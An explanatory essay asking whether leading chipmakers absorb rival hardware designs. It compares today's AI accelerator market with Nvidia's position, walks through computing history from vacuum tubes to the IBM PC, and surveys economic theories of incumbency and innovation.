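# Do Incumbent Chipmakers Absorb Hardware Breakthroughs? AI Accelerators and the Record of Past Computing Shifts

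## What the claim says and what would count against it

One firm has usually led each large hardware market: IBM in mainframes, Intel in personal computers, and now Nvidia in AI chips. Rivals have regularly produced designs that beat the leader's on speed, price or power consumption. A common view in the industry is that these designs seldom threaten the leader for long, because it copies them, buys the companies behind them, or improves its own product until it catches up. If so, the many firms now building AI chips pose little threat to Nvidia. There have been enough cases since the vacuum tube to test this view.

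A processor is a chip that carries out a program, which is a long list of simple commands such as adding two numbers or fetching a number from memory. The commands a processor can execute make up its instruction set. Intel's PC chips use an instruction set called x86, while nearly all phones use Arm's. Programmers usually write in a language like C, and a program called a compiler translates the text into commands for one instruction set. An Arm chip cannot run a program compiled for x86. Whoever owns the original text can compile it again for Arm, but a customer who bought only the finished program needs software to translate it, which usually makes it run slower.

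A general-purpose processor handles any program reasonably well. An accelerator gives up some of that range to do one kind of heavy computation much faster. In AI, that computation is matrix multiplication. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, as a sequence of matrix multiplications with lighter operations in between. No entry in the product of two matrices depends on any other entry, so a chip with thousands of multipliers can work on thousands of entries at once. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), which began as chips for video games, do this with many programmable arithmetic units. Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) use large grids of multipliers that are less flexible. The most specialized chips are ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits) built for a single task, which can run little or nothing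 else.

Kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, do the multiplying, and specialists tune them heavily. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models write kernels, shows the same trivial kernel, which adds two lists of numbers, written for three makes of chip. The Nvidia version is in CUDA, the company's programming system for its GPUs, and uses thread numbers to divide up the additions. In Huawei's language, the programmer controls memory transfers and queues. The TPU version uses Python syntax and hides most of these details.

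Getting a kernel to run on another chip is easier than getting it to run fast. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, supplies tools that convert CUDA code automatically, and most programs work after conversion. But Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64, so a kernel with the number 32 written into it will probably run poorly on AMD, as Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, which describes moving Meta's recommendation models. A kernel also cuts its matrices into tiles that fit the fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Nvidia's B200 has 256 kilobytes of this memory per unit and AMD's MI350X has 160, so a tile that fills the B200's memory is too large for the MI350X's. The two chips have almost the same peak speed on paper, but reworking the models and kernels for AMD made training up to 1.5 times faster than a direct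 port did.

The penalty can be much larger than that. On Arm's Mali-G71 phone GPU, one software library's default matrix kernel reaches less than 15% of the best possible speed for some input sizes, according to *A Few Fit Most* (2025). Triton, a language for writing one kernel that runs on several makes of chip, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that when Meta moved 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to its own accelerator, 11 ran well enough unchanged and 5 needed rewriting. Kernels can also be correct but slow. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), an AI coding agent wrote Triton kernels for six platforms and got 83 to 96% of them right, but their speed score dropped from 0.86 on Nvidia to 0.18 on one of the others.

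A comparison between chips is therefore always partly a comparison between kernels. Between February and May 2026, AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens (word fragments) a second on one large language model, with no change to the chip or to the response speed for each user. In *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference*, the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) attributed the gain to new kernels and better settings. A rival's design may be much better than it looks in its first months.

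### Two forms of the claim

People tend to confuse the strong claim that the leading chipmaker soon takes over any good new design with the weaker claim that leaders survive most new designs. *Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing*, an essay from a semiconductor newsletter, describes two scenarios for Nvidia without choosing between them. In one, which is close to the strong claim, Nvidia absorbs whatever threatening technology a challenger develops. In the other, its dominance erodes.

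Absorption here means that the incumbent, the firm in the lead when the new design appears, keeps its lead by copying the rival, buying it or outpacing it. The incumbent can copy by building the new idea into its own next design, as Intel did in the 1990s with ideas from the rival RISC processors, which used simpler instructions. It can buy the firm, or license its design and hire its team. Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, a startup whose chips run finished AI models with very short delays, is a recent example. Or it can keep its old design and overtake the rival through scale, manufacturing and steady improvement, as Intel's PC chips did when they beat the Alpha, a faster processor from Digital Equipment Corporation. The alternative is displacement, in which the new design wins and the incumbent loses the lead in the market that matters. Intel's failure in phones, where Arm's designs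 won, is the standard example.

The weak and strong forms of the claim differ on cases where an incumbent outpaces a new technology without adopting it. If Intel beat the Alpha this way, the Alpha supports the weak form and counts against the strong one. The case is not clear-cut, though, because by the essay's account Intel also ended up with Alpha's innovations and DEC's engineers.

A single good design that the leader neither copied nor bought would refute the strong form of the claim, provided that the definition of "good" does not depend on the outcome. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss any design that the leader ignored and survived as not good enough, and no evidence could count against the claim. The sensible test is whether the design clearly beat the leader's product at the time on something buyers were paying for, whatever happened afterwards.

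Testing the weak form requires counting cases. One or two displacements would not refute it, but a large share would. A small share arguably would too, if those few cases accounted for most of the money in the decade that followed. A firm that absorbed nine niche chips but missed the smartphone would have a 90% success rate and still do badly over that decade.

### Where the market ends

The count also depends on how one defines the market. Intel kept the PC market but lost the phone market, so Arm counts as a breakthrough that Intel survived if the market is PC processors, but as one that displaced Intel if the market is processors for all personal devices. *Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing* argues that incumbents rarely fall to direct competitors and are instead undone by a shift to a new kind of device or use. If so, an incumbent can be displaced even while it beats every competitor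 in its own market.

Arguments about Nvidia face the same difficulty. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) puts its share of high-end data-centre AI chips at around 80%. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's then chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defined the market narrowly. He pointed out that Nvidia's growth comes from AI and that 60% of its revenue comes from five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. These companies, he said, have the resources to write their own kernels, and Google already does most of its computing on TPUs. Huang defined the market more broadly, saying that Nvidia sells accelerated computing of all kinds, including for molecular simulation and data processing, and that the hyperscalers rent most of their Nvidia chips to other customers. He attributed all the growth of TPUs and Amazon's equivalent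 chips to one buyer, the AI company Anthropic.

Each man has a reasonable argument if the market is defined his way. The chips Google builds for its own data centres are not sold on the open market, so they can take a great deal of potential business from Nvidia without changing its share of chips sold.

### Four questions for each case

Four questions make cases from different decades comparable:

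1. What was new in the design?
2. Could the leader build it?
3. Did existing software carry over?
4. Who led the market five to ten years on?

The claim needs to define the novelty precisely, because a market leader often adopts only the useful part of it. Intel, for example, adopted RISC techniques but kept the x86 instruction set.

Whether a leader could build the new technology depends partly on commercial considerations. *Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing* attributes DEC's fall to its inability to let new products take sales from profitable old ones, and cites the billion dollars DEC spent defending its existing line with the VAX 9000. Leaders' own testimony on this point needs careful reading. Huang told Patel that Nvidia could build rival designs, including chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, but that its simulations showed them to be worse. Yet Nvidia had just taken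 on Groq's technology, although Groq's design had not changed much. In the same answer, Huang explained that some customers had begun to pay extra for faster responses, which made a chip with lower total throughput worth having.

Software may not carry over even between two chips from the same company. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that AMD's MI455X has a completely different instruction set from its MI355X and needs different kernels, whereas Nvidia's Rubin stays close to its predecessor, Blackwell. A customer that has already moved its software to AMD may therefore have to redo part of that work.

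Five to ten years gives buyers time to replace their machines and rewrite their programs. By that standard, it is too early to judge any accelerator released after 2021.

### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration, suppose a startup settles on a design that does 5 times as much computing per dollar as the leader's current chip, but needs three years to finish, manufacture and ship it. If the leader's computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, it would grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 in that time. The startup's chip would then do 5/3.375, or about 1.5, times as much computing per dollar as the leader's, so a buyer would save about 32% on the same amount of computing.

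Against this stands the switching cost, mostly the labour of moving software. Put it at $30 million. A buyer who would otherwise spend $1 billion on the leader's chips saves $325 million and comes out $295 million ahead. A buyer who would spend $20 million saves $6.5 million and ends up $23.5 million worse off. The move pays only when spending exceeds the switching cost divided by the saving, here about $92 million, and that threshold depends heavily on the delay:

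| Years until the chip ships | Leader's improvement | Startup's remaining lead | Buyer's saving | Spending above which a $30 million move pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3.3 times | 70% | $43 million |
| 2 | 2.25 times | 2.2 times | 55% | $55 million |
| 3 | 3.375 times | 1.5 times | 32.5% | $92 million |
| 4 | 5.06 times | 0.99 times | none | never |

One more year of delay would erase a fivefold advantage. The startup's price hardly matters to the small buyer, who would be $10 million worse off even if the chips were free. Huang claimed in 2024 that rivals could not win even with free chips (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says even free AI chips from his competitors can't beat Nvidia's GPUs*), though his reason was the total cost of running a data centre, which includes much more than the chips.

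The leader could also cut prices. Patel put Nvidia's gross margin at about 70%. At that margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs $30 to make, so the leader could match the startup by charging $67.50 and still have a 56% margin.

Peake notes that the speed of ordinary processors on a single task grew 52% a year in the 1980s, close to the assumed rate of 1.5 times a year, but only 3% a year by 2018. At 3%, the startup's fivefold lead would still be 4.6 after three years. Huang claimed a fiftyfold gain in energy efficiency between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which he put three years apart, with only 75% of improvement coming from the transistors. A fiftyfold gain in three years is 3.7 times a year, and at that pace a fivefold lead lasts about 15 months. The figure comes from a vendor and is for energy, not dollars, but it does suggest that 1.5 is a cautious assumption for AI chips.

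Sohu, an ASIC for transformers that the startup Etched announced in 2024, is an example of a shrinking lead. By the company's own figures, relayed by TechPowerUp, a server with eight Sohu chips produced 500,000 tokens a second, compared with 25,000 for eight of Nvidia's H100s and 43,000 for eight of the newer B200s. One Nvidia generation had cut the lead from 20 times to under 12. Etched announced its full systems in June 2026 (Mujtaba, 2026, *Etched Pulls 400+ Engineers From NVIDIA, TSMC & More*), with another Nvidia generation, Rubin, due the same year.

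The $30 million switching cost is the least certain number in the example. For the most advanced AI models, *Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing* puts the cost of moving training to other hardware at hundreds of millions of dollars and several years of engineering. At $325 million, even the billion-dollar buyer has no reason to switch. But AI may be lowering the cost. Anthropic said in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had cut the software work of bringing AMD's MI355X into use from up to 12 months to about three days (Downing 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). The three days covered only prompt processing for one model. If switching cost $3 million, the threshold would fall from $92 million to about $9 million, and the buyer with $20 million to spend would switch and come out $3.5 million ahead.

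## From vacuum tubes to the personal computer, 1947 to 1990

Vacuum tubes amplified and switched signals in the electronic equipment of the 1940s. These were glass bulbs in which a small voltage controlled a larger current, and they ran hot and burned out. In December 1947, physicists at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, got the same effect from a piece of germanium. Their device, the transistor, was smaller, ran cooler, and lasted longer.

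The leading American tube makers were large electrical companies such as RCA, General Electric (GE) and Sylvania. RCA had built its position on patents. According to Langlois (2019), in *Organizing the Electronic Century*, pooling and cross-licensing gave it rights to more than 2,000 of them, covering nearly all of radio. AT&T, by contrast, licensed its transistor patents widely, disclosed its methods and let other companies' engineers visit. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, interpreted this as a bet that other firms' improvements would be worth more to the telephone business than a monopoly. With access to the new technology, the tube makers adopted it early, and five of them were among the ten largest American transistor suppliers in 1955.

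They also spent heavily on semiconductor research. Langlois and Steinmueller reprint figures for 1959 from the economist John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, and eight tube makers received 78% of the government's money for semiconductor research and paid for half of the research that companies funded themselves, but they made only 37% of the sales. That was 27 cents of research for each dollar of sales, compared with 12 cents at the newer firms. The comparison may make the newer firms look better than they were, since legal constraints kept AT&T out of the open market, but it rules out neglect as the explanation.

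The lists of leading American suppliers show what followed. They leave out firms that made chips only for themselves, and an asterisk marks a company that had been a large tube maker.

| Rank | 1955 (transistors) | 1960 (semiconductors) | 1965 (semiconductors) | 1975 (integrated circuits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hughes | Texas Instruments | Texas Instruments | Texas Instruments |
| 2 | Transitron | Transitron | Motorola | Fairchild |
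| 3 | Philco* | Philco* | Fairchild | National |
| 4 | Sylvania* | General Electric* | General Instrument | Intel |
| 5 | Texas Instruments | RCA* | General Electric* | Motorola |
| 6 | General Electric* | Motorola | RCA* | Rockwell |
| 7 | RCA* | Clevite | Sprague | General Instrument |
| 8 | Westinghouse* | Fairchild | Philco-Ford* | RCA* |
| 9 | Motorola | Hughes | Transitron | Signetics (Philips) |
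| 10 | Clevite | Sylvania* | Raytheon* | American Microsystems |

By 1975 RCA was the only American tube maker left among the leading semiconductor firms. Philips, the Dutch tube maker, was also among them because it bought Signetics, a California chip firm, that year. Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, used the tube makers as a leading example in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He counted two of the ten largest tube makers of 1955 as semiconductor leaders twenty years later. Some of the others had not invested in semiconductors, some had backed the wrong version of the technology, and some had tried to defend their tube business and compete in transistors inside the same organisation.

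### Why the tube makers fell behind

Large and small transistor makers fared differently partly because they chose different customers. In the late 1950s Time's *Transistor Transition* reported that RCA, GE and Sylvania dominated transistors for consumer goods, which did not need close tolerances, while Texas Instruments, Transitron and other small firms led in many high-quality parts. Industrial and military buyers bought a third of the units but accounted for two-thirds of the revenue, so they paid about four times as much per part as other buyers. Military buyers also wanted silicon, which behaves more predictably than germanium as temperatures change. In 1957 the average silicon transistor sold for $17.81 and the average germanium one for $1.85.

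Then Fairchild, started in 1957 by eight former employees of the transistor's co-inventor William Shockley, developed a way to make silicon transistors cheaply. In its planar process, a layer of oxide covers a flat silicon wafer. Workers open small windows in the oxide and let impurities diffuse through them into the silicon, which forms the working parts of many transistors at once. The oxide stays on and protects the surface. Metal lines laid over it can join the transistors into a complete circuit, which is how Fairchild's Robert Noyce arrived at a practical integrated circuit, or chip, in 1959. Germanium does not suit the process. By 1964 silicon transistors brought in more money than germanium ones, and by 1965 their average price was 86 cents. The Army had paid for pilot production lines at GE, RCA, Raytheon, Sylvania and other firms, but the planar process made obsolete most of the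 lines that the military had helped to fund.

Vacuum tubes were also still selling. Electronics World's *15 Billion Dollar Electronics Market* (1963) put American sales of receiving tubes, the kind used in radios and televisions, at $295 million in 1962. Transistor sales that year, fifteen years after the transistor's invention, came to about $292 million, calculated from the prices and quantities in Langlois and Steinmueller. A tube maker that pushed transistors hard would have taken sales from its own tubes, which economists call cannibalisation. Around 1960 the manufacturers' trade group published a booklet comparing the two devices. Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* (2019) calls the booklet propaganda for the tube.

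Langlois and Steinmueller favour management attention as the explanation. Semiconductors dominated corporate strategy at Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Motorola, but were a small division at GE and RCA, which also made products such as turbines and televisions. This explanation fits the figures better than technical incapacity does, since the old firms could plainly make transistors. Cannibalisation could also have contributed, because a small semiconductor division in a company that profits from tubes faces both problems.

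### IBM changes its parts and keeps its customers

IBM bought tubes and sold computers, so to IBM the transistor was simply a better part. Time magazine put the reliability of semiconductors at 99.9%, against 80 to 95% for comparable tubes, and a computer could contain thousands of tubes. IBM bought its transistors from other companies at first, and in 1957 it chose Texas Instruments as its lead supplier in a deal that included patent licence exchanges and joint development. It then designed an automated transistor production line, which it shipped to Texas Instruments in 1959. By 1960 IBM had its own components division, and by the 1970s it made more integrated circuits than any other company in the world.

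IBM's switch from vacuum tubes to transistors required little adjustment from its customers, because the new circuits could carry out the old instruction set. The transistorized IBM 7090 of 1959 ran programs written for its tube-based predecessor, the 709, several times faster.

IBM was vulnerable because its product lines had different instruction sets. A company that outgrew its 1401, a small business computer that IBM had installed by the thousands, had to rewrite its programs to move to a larger IBM machine, and it could just as easily rewrite them for a competitor's.

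System/360, which IBM announced in April 1964, was meant to end this. Its six models shared one instruction set, and the largest was roughly 50 times as fast as the smallest. Microprogramming made this affordable. In most of the models, a fast internal memory held a tiny program for each instruction, which broke it into steps that the model's hardware could perform. Programmers used the same instruction to add two 32-bit numbers on any model. The Model 30, the smallest, handled 8 bits at a time and needed four passes, while a larger model with wider circuits needed one.

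Microprogramming also gave IBM a way to keep its 1401 customers. The 1401's instructions worked on decimal characters in strings of any length and had little in common with the 360's. An ordinary program could have imitated the 1401, but it would have needed many 360 instructions for each old one. IBM instead put a second set of microprograms in the Model 30, so that the hardware carried out 1401 instructions directly. This technique, called emulation, let customers run their old programs, often faster than before, and rewrite them when it suited them. IBM needed it badly because in December 1963 Honeywell had announced a faster and cheaper machine, the Honeywell 200, with software called Liberator that converted 1401 programs.

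In 1966, *Fortune* put the cost of the whole project at $5 billion, more than IBM's revenue of about $3.2 billion in the year of the announcement.

IBM thought integrated circuits too immature for the 360 and instead mounted separate tiny transistors on ceramic modules. RCA's competing Spectra 70 range copied most of the 360's instruction set and had more advanced components, with integrated circuits in its larger models. But RCA's machines could not run IBM's operating system, the software that manages a computer's other programs, and RCA had nothing like IBM's sales and service force. It left the computer business in 1971 and wrote off nearly half a billion dollars. IBM moved to integrated circuits in 1970 with System/370, which could still run the 360's programs. This is a clear case of outpacing, followed by copying once the technology had matured.

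Compatibility protected IBM only until rivals could build fully compatible machines. In 1975 Gene Amdahl, one of the 360's chief designers, began selling mainframes that ran IBM's operating system. His company took a share of the market, but IBM kept the lead.

### DEC and the minicomputer

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), founded in 1957, sold to people IBM had little interest in. Its PDP-8, introduced in 1965, cost $18,000, while the cheapest System/360 cost over $130,000 to buy. The buyers were laboratories, factories and engineers who wrote their own programs and repaired their own equipment. They had no library of 1401 programs to preserve, so IBM's main advantage did not matter to them. The revenue from an $18,000 machine also could not cover the salesmen and support staff that came with a mainframe.

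DEC's revenue reached $1 billion in 1977, the year it introduced the VAX, a larger machine whose 32-bit addresses let programs use far more memory than DEC's earlier designs allowed. The first models could also run programs written for the PDP-11, DEC's previous bestseller, so customers could keep their software when they upgraded, as IBM's customers had done through emulation. During the 1980s DEC used the VAX instruction set in machines ranging from desktops to competitors of mainframes, and sold them to offices as well as laboratories, while IBM's mid-sized computers still came in several incompatible families. By the end of the decade DEC was the second-largest computer company in the world, with revenue of around $13 billion.

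IBM's direct reply to DEC, the 9370 of 1986, sold poorly. The AS/400 of 1988 did much better, largely because owners of IBM's older small business machines could keep using their programs on it. IBM kept those customers but did not win back the ones DEC had taken.

DEC in turn lost business to smaller computers. In 1982 it introduced three personal computers that were incompatible with one another, and the most conventional of them, the Rainbow, could not run many programs written for IBM's PC. Networks of PCs and workstations (powerful desktop machines for engineers) gradually took over work that departments had done on a shared VAX. DEC responded with the VAX 9000, a costly machine at the top of its range, but this did not stop the shift. DEC began losing money in the early 1990s, and in 1998 it was bought for $9.6 billion by Compaq, which had built its business on copies of the IBM PC.

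DEC's competitors declined too, which makes it hard to accept the claim in *Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing* that DEC simply "lost to itself". Wang went bankrupt in 1992, Prime stopped making computers at about the same time, and Data General shrank until a storage company bought it. All of them may have been poorly managed, but more likely a firm dependent on minicomputer margins had no comfortable way to sell PCs. Clayton Christensen later built a theory around cases like these.

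### The IBM PC

IBM treated the personal computer differently from the minicomputer. It saw the market early, entered it quickly and had a small team in Florida, far from the mainframe divisions, develop the machine. To finish in about a year, the team bought most of the parts from other companies. The processor was Intel's 8088, and the operating system came from Microsoft, which kept the right to sell it to others. IBM announced the PC in August 1981 and published its technical details so that other companies would make software and add-on cards.

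Langlois notes that IBM sold 750,000 PCs in the first two years, 26% of the market. The main part that IBM owned was the BIOS, a small program stored in the machine that linked the operating system to the hardware. Compaq's engineers wrote a substitute without copying IBM's code and were selling a compatible machine by early 1983. Other companies soon offered substitutes to anyone who wanted to build a PC. Customers could now switch from IBM to Compaq and keep all their programs, so the switching cost that had protected IBM in mainframes had almost vanished.

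IBM lost control of the PC in stages. In 1986 Compaq brought out a PC with Intel's new 386 processor months before IBM did, and buyers accepted it as the next step for the PC without waiting for IBM's approval. In 1987 IBM tried to regain control with the PS/2, which used proprietary internal connections for add-on cards and would not take existing cards. Its competitors kept the old design and then extended it together. When Microsoft released Windows 3.0 in 1990, it was selling the software that nearly every PC maker needed, and Intel, by then the only source of the 386, held a similar position in processors. IBM was still the largest seller of PCs, so by market share it had absorbed the microcomputer, but most of the control had gone to Microsoft and Intel, two of its suppliers.

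In 1982 IBM agreed to pay $250 million for 12% of Intel, and it sold its holding in 1987.

*Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) attributes IBM's trouble mainly to assets that the old and new businesses had to share, such as the company's reputation and its relations with large customers, rather than to fear of cannibalisation or lack of skill. The PC team was at first free to act like a startup. As the PC grew, the team's choices began to affect what corporate buyers expected of IBM as a whole, and the company brought the unit back under central control. The timing fits this explanation, since IBM was quickest and most successful when the unit had the most freedom. But after 1985 IBM also faced dozens of capable cloners, and it is hard to say how much better a freer unit would have done.

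### Why platforms outlast machines

In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein examined thirty years of the industry to explain why leadership in computing had been stable for so long and then broke down. They concluded that the real competitors were platforms. A platform is a set of standard components, such as an instruction set, an operating system and the equipment that connects to them, around which buyers and sellers make their own investments. System/360 and its successors were one platform, the VAX was another and the PC a third.

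A platform outlives its hardware because customers can replace the parts one at a time. A bank with a System/360 could buy a 370, keep its programs and trained staff, and add new disk drives a year later. Each purchase made the next one from the same family more attractive. Software houses wrote for the machines that most customers had, which drew in more customers. An entrant with a better processor had to overcome both customers' existing investments and the software advantage of established platforms, so the market for any one kind of user tended to support only a few platforms. RCA's failure with the Spectra 70 fits this pattern.

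That is also why successful entrants usually started with customers the leader did not serve. The laboratories that bought from DEC and the hobbyists who bought the first microcomputers in the mid-1970s had no existing investment to abandon, and the leader had little reason to fight for them. Without direct competition from the leader, the new platform could attract software and use its sales revenue to improve its hardware. Eventually it became good enough for the leader's least demanding customers, or for new tasks that the leader's customers had not yet put on a mainframe. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this indirect entry. The VAX reached IBM's office customers this way in the 1980s. Networks of PCs and servers reached its mainframe customers around 1990, and IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993.

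With the PC, several firms also came to share one platform. IBM had supplied nearly everything in mainframes, so customers attached to the platform were tied to IBM. PC buyers were just as attached to their software, but that attachment benefited Microsoft and Intel, so IBM could lose the lead even if every customer stayed on the platform.

The account is persuasive as history, and it explains better than chip performance does why RCA failed and DEC succeeded, but it is weaker as a forecast. It does not predict when a young platform will cross into the incumbent's market, and many never did. Commodore sold millions of home computers to people IBM did not serve, but its machines did not spread beyond the home. Someone looking at DEC and Commodore in their early years would have had trouble telling which would later threaten IBM.

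### Few cases, and famous ones

These episodes are remembered because the new technology won, but other technologies from the same years failed. Each of the American armed services ran its own programme to shrink electronic circuits in the 1950s. Langlois and Steinmueller report that every technology the services pushed failed, while the private projects at Fairchild and Texas Instruments succeeded. Westinghouse, a tube maker, moved about 50 professionals onto the Air Force's programme, molecular electronics. Competitors that ignored molecular electronics made the right decision, but such decisions are rarely remembered, so a list of famous cases makes ignoring new technology look more dangerous than it was.

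The bias also runs the other way. When IBM replaced magnetic memory with semiconductor memory in the 1970s, its customers got better computers and its position hardly changed. Few people now describe this breakthrough as one that the incumbent survived. Nobody has a full list of the designs that beat a leader's product in these decades, so the share that leaders absorbed is unknown.

Tube makers fared differently in Japan. The country's main transistor producers in the 1950s and 1960s were diversified electronics companies, some of which had made tubes. They had smaller tube businesses to protect than American tube makers did, and the government kept foreign competitors out with tariffs, quotas and a near-ban on foreign investment. About two-thirds of Japan's transistor output went into portable radios in 1957 and 1958, and the country exported more semiconductors than it imported from 1956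 to 1968. By the late 1980s, the three largest chip suppliers in the world were NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi, all of which had made tubes.

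## Economists' explanations and how they were tested, 1962 to 2025

The American tube makers could make transistors but still lost the market for them. Joseph Schumpeter, whose work began the modern debate about monopoly and invention, argued in 1942 that large firms gave research a more stable base than small competing firms could, which makes the tube makers' failure puzzling. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave a reason to expect such failures. A monopolist's profits from a better product partly replace profits it was already earning, so it gains less from the invention than a newcomer would.

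### The replacement effect and pre-emption

Suppose one firm makes all the AI accelerators in a market. If it charges P thousand dollars per chip, it can sell (100 − P) thousand chips a year, and each chip costs $60,000 to make. With this demand, the most profitable price is halfway between $100,000 and the cost of a chip. The firm therefore charges $80,000, sells 20,000 chips and earns $20,000 on each, or $400 million a year. A new design then cuts the cost of an equally fast chip to $40,000. The most profitable price falls to $70,000, sales rise to 30,000 chips, and annual profit rises by $500 million to $900 million.

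Now suppose many small firms make the old chip, and competition keeps its price at cost, $60,000. An outsider who patents the new design can license it to them for $20,000 a chip, since they would return to the old design if the royalty were higher. The firms sell 40,000 chips and pay $800 million in royalties. The outsider had no earlier profit to lose, so the research is worth the full $800 million to it, compared with only $500 million to the monopolist.

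If the new design cut the cost to $10,000, the best price would be $55,000, which is less than the old chip costs to make. Economists call such an invention drastic, because the old product can no longer compete. Whoever owned it would earn $2,025 million, but the monopolist would gain $400 million less than an outsider, because it was already earning that much. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature, calls this shortfall the replacement effect, the economist Jean Tirole's term for how cannibalisation reduces the incentive to spend on research.

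Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent for its own market. He treated a leader that newcomers can attack with their own inventions, as they can Nvidia, as closer to competition than to monopoly. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analyzed a case in which an outsider can bid for the same invention and the firm that spends more is sure to get the patent. If the outsider wins the $40,000 design, it can sell at just under $60,000, a price the leader cannot match without a loss. The outsider then makes about $800 million and the leader makes nothing. If the leader wins, it makes $900 million. Arrow's monopolist compared that $900 million with $400 million, but this leader compares it with zero, so it will outbid the outsider.

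| Yearly profit or gain, $ million | Cost falls to $40,000 | Cost falls to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit with the old chip | 400 | 400 |
| Leader's profit with the new chip | 900 | 2,025 |
| Leader's gain if no outsider can invent it | 500 | 1,625 |
| Outsider's gain | 800 | 2,025 |
| Leader's gain if an outsider would otherwise get it | 900 | 2,025 |

The prediction reverses because the leader loses its old profit whether or not it invents. Its extra $100 million is the difference between what a monopoly earns and what the old and new chips would earn in total if they competed. When the invention is drastic, the old chip can't compete with the new one, so the two bids are equal.

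Reinganum (1984) replied in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* that research differs from an auction because spending more improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The leader keeps earning its $400 million until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. Suppose each side thinks the other has a 20% chance of finding the $40,000 design this year, and that a coin toss decides who gets the patent if both find it. Success is worth 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 450 = $490 million to the leader and 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 400 = $720 million to the outsider. The leader has more to gain only if each side thinks the other's chance is above about 86%. With the drastic design, the outsider has more to gain at any chance below 100%.

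Reinganum concluded that the incumbent would invest less than its challenger and would win the patent less than half the time. This result holds for drastic inventions and some lesser ones. Gilbert notes that when the old technology is a close substitute for the new, the incumbent again pre-empts its challenger, and in some numerical examples spends more than twice as much.

Together, the three arguments imply that a leading chipmaker will work hard on improvements its rivals are sure to make, such as more memory or a newer manufacturing process. They also imply that it will work less on radical designs that may fail, and that those designs will come mostly from outsiders.

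Two facts about real chips complicate this. First, a patent on one design rarely keeps rivals out of a market, because engineers can usually find another way to multiply matrices quickly. Pre-emption works only if rivals have no other way in, which Gilbert lists among its assumptions. Second, a new chip may do something different from the old one, whereas Arrow considered only a cheaper way to make the same product. A leader can then sell both chips and charge more to customers who value the new one. *Product Innovation Incentives* analyzes such a case and finds that a monopolist can have more reason to innovate than a competitor if the new product is of higher quality. Nvidia's interest in Groq's fast-response chips, which it can sell beside its GPUs, fits this case better than Arrow's.

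Gilbert also describes models in which firms accumulate experience. In some, a firm that is far enough ahead can guarantee that it wins, and its rivals give up. In Ulrich Doraszelski's simulations, the leader may instead coast on what it already knows while a follower spends more to catch up. The outcome depends on how quickly the returns to experience diminish, which is hard to measure in any industry.

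### What a firm needs besides the invention

All of these models assume that the owner of a better design can make and sell it. In his 1986 article *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, the Berkeley economist David Teece considered owners who cannot, and explained why inventors so often lose the profit to imitators. In the early 1970s, the British company EMI brought out the first CT scanner, which uses X-rays to build pictures of the inside of the body. Hospitals needed training and repairs as well as the machine, and General Electric already sold and serviced hospital X-ray equipment. About eight years after entering the American market, EMI had left the scanner business.

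Teece used the term "complementary assets" for things like GE's service network. He expected the owner of such assets to come out ahead when an idea is easy to imitate and the assets needed to sell it are hard to acquire. A company that owns both factories and sales channels therefore doesn't need to invent first and can enter after the market settles on a design. RCA's failure with the Spectra 70 is an example.

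A chip startup today can rent some of these assets. It can pay a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture its product. It cannot rent the kernels, libraries and trained programmers that customers have built up around the leader's chips, so on Teece's account software is the key asset. His argument is weaker when buyers of a new design never depended on the old assets, as with the laboratories that bought DEC's minicomputers.

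Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that copying also takes knowledge, because a firm's ability to recognise a useful outside idea, understand it and commercialise it depends on what the firm already knows. They called this ability absorptive capacity. A firm's research therefore produces its own inventions and also improves its ability to use other people's. In data on American manufacturers, they found that firms did more of their own research where the useful outside knowledge came from basic science, which takes more work to apply, than where it came from applied fields.

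This gives a chip leader a reason to pay for research on designs it doesn't intend to sell. It also implies that a leader can copy a new circuit inside a familiar kind of chip more easily than it can copy an unfamiliar kind of chip. But Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark showed in the same year that it is not obvious what counts as familiar. They studied photolithography tools, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers.

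In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark separated knowledge of a machine's parts from knowledge of how the parts fit together. They called an innovation architectural if it keeps the parts but changes how they connect. Such an innovation looks minor to an established firm but can make much of its experience useless. Early photolithography tools, for example, pressed a patterned mask against the wafer, which damaged both. The next generation, proximity aligners, left a tiny gap between them. The parts were nearly the same, but the machine now had to hold the gap exactly while it exposed the wafer, so the gap-setting mechanism mattered far more.

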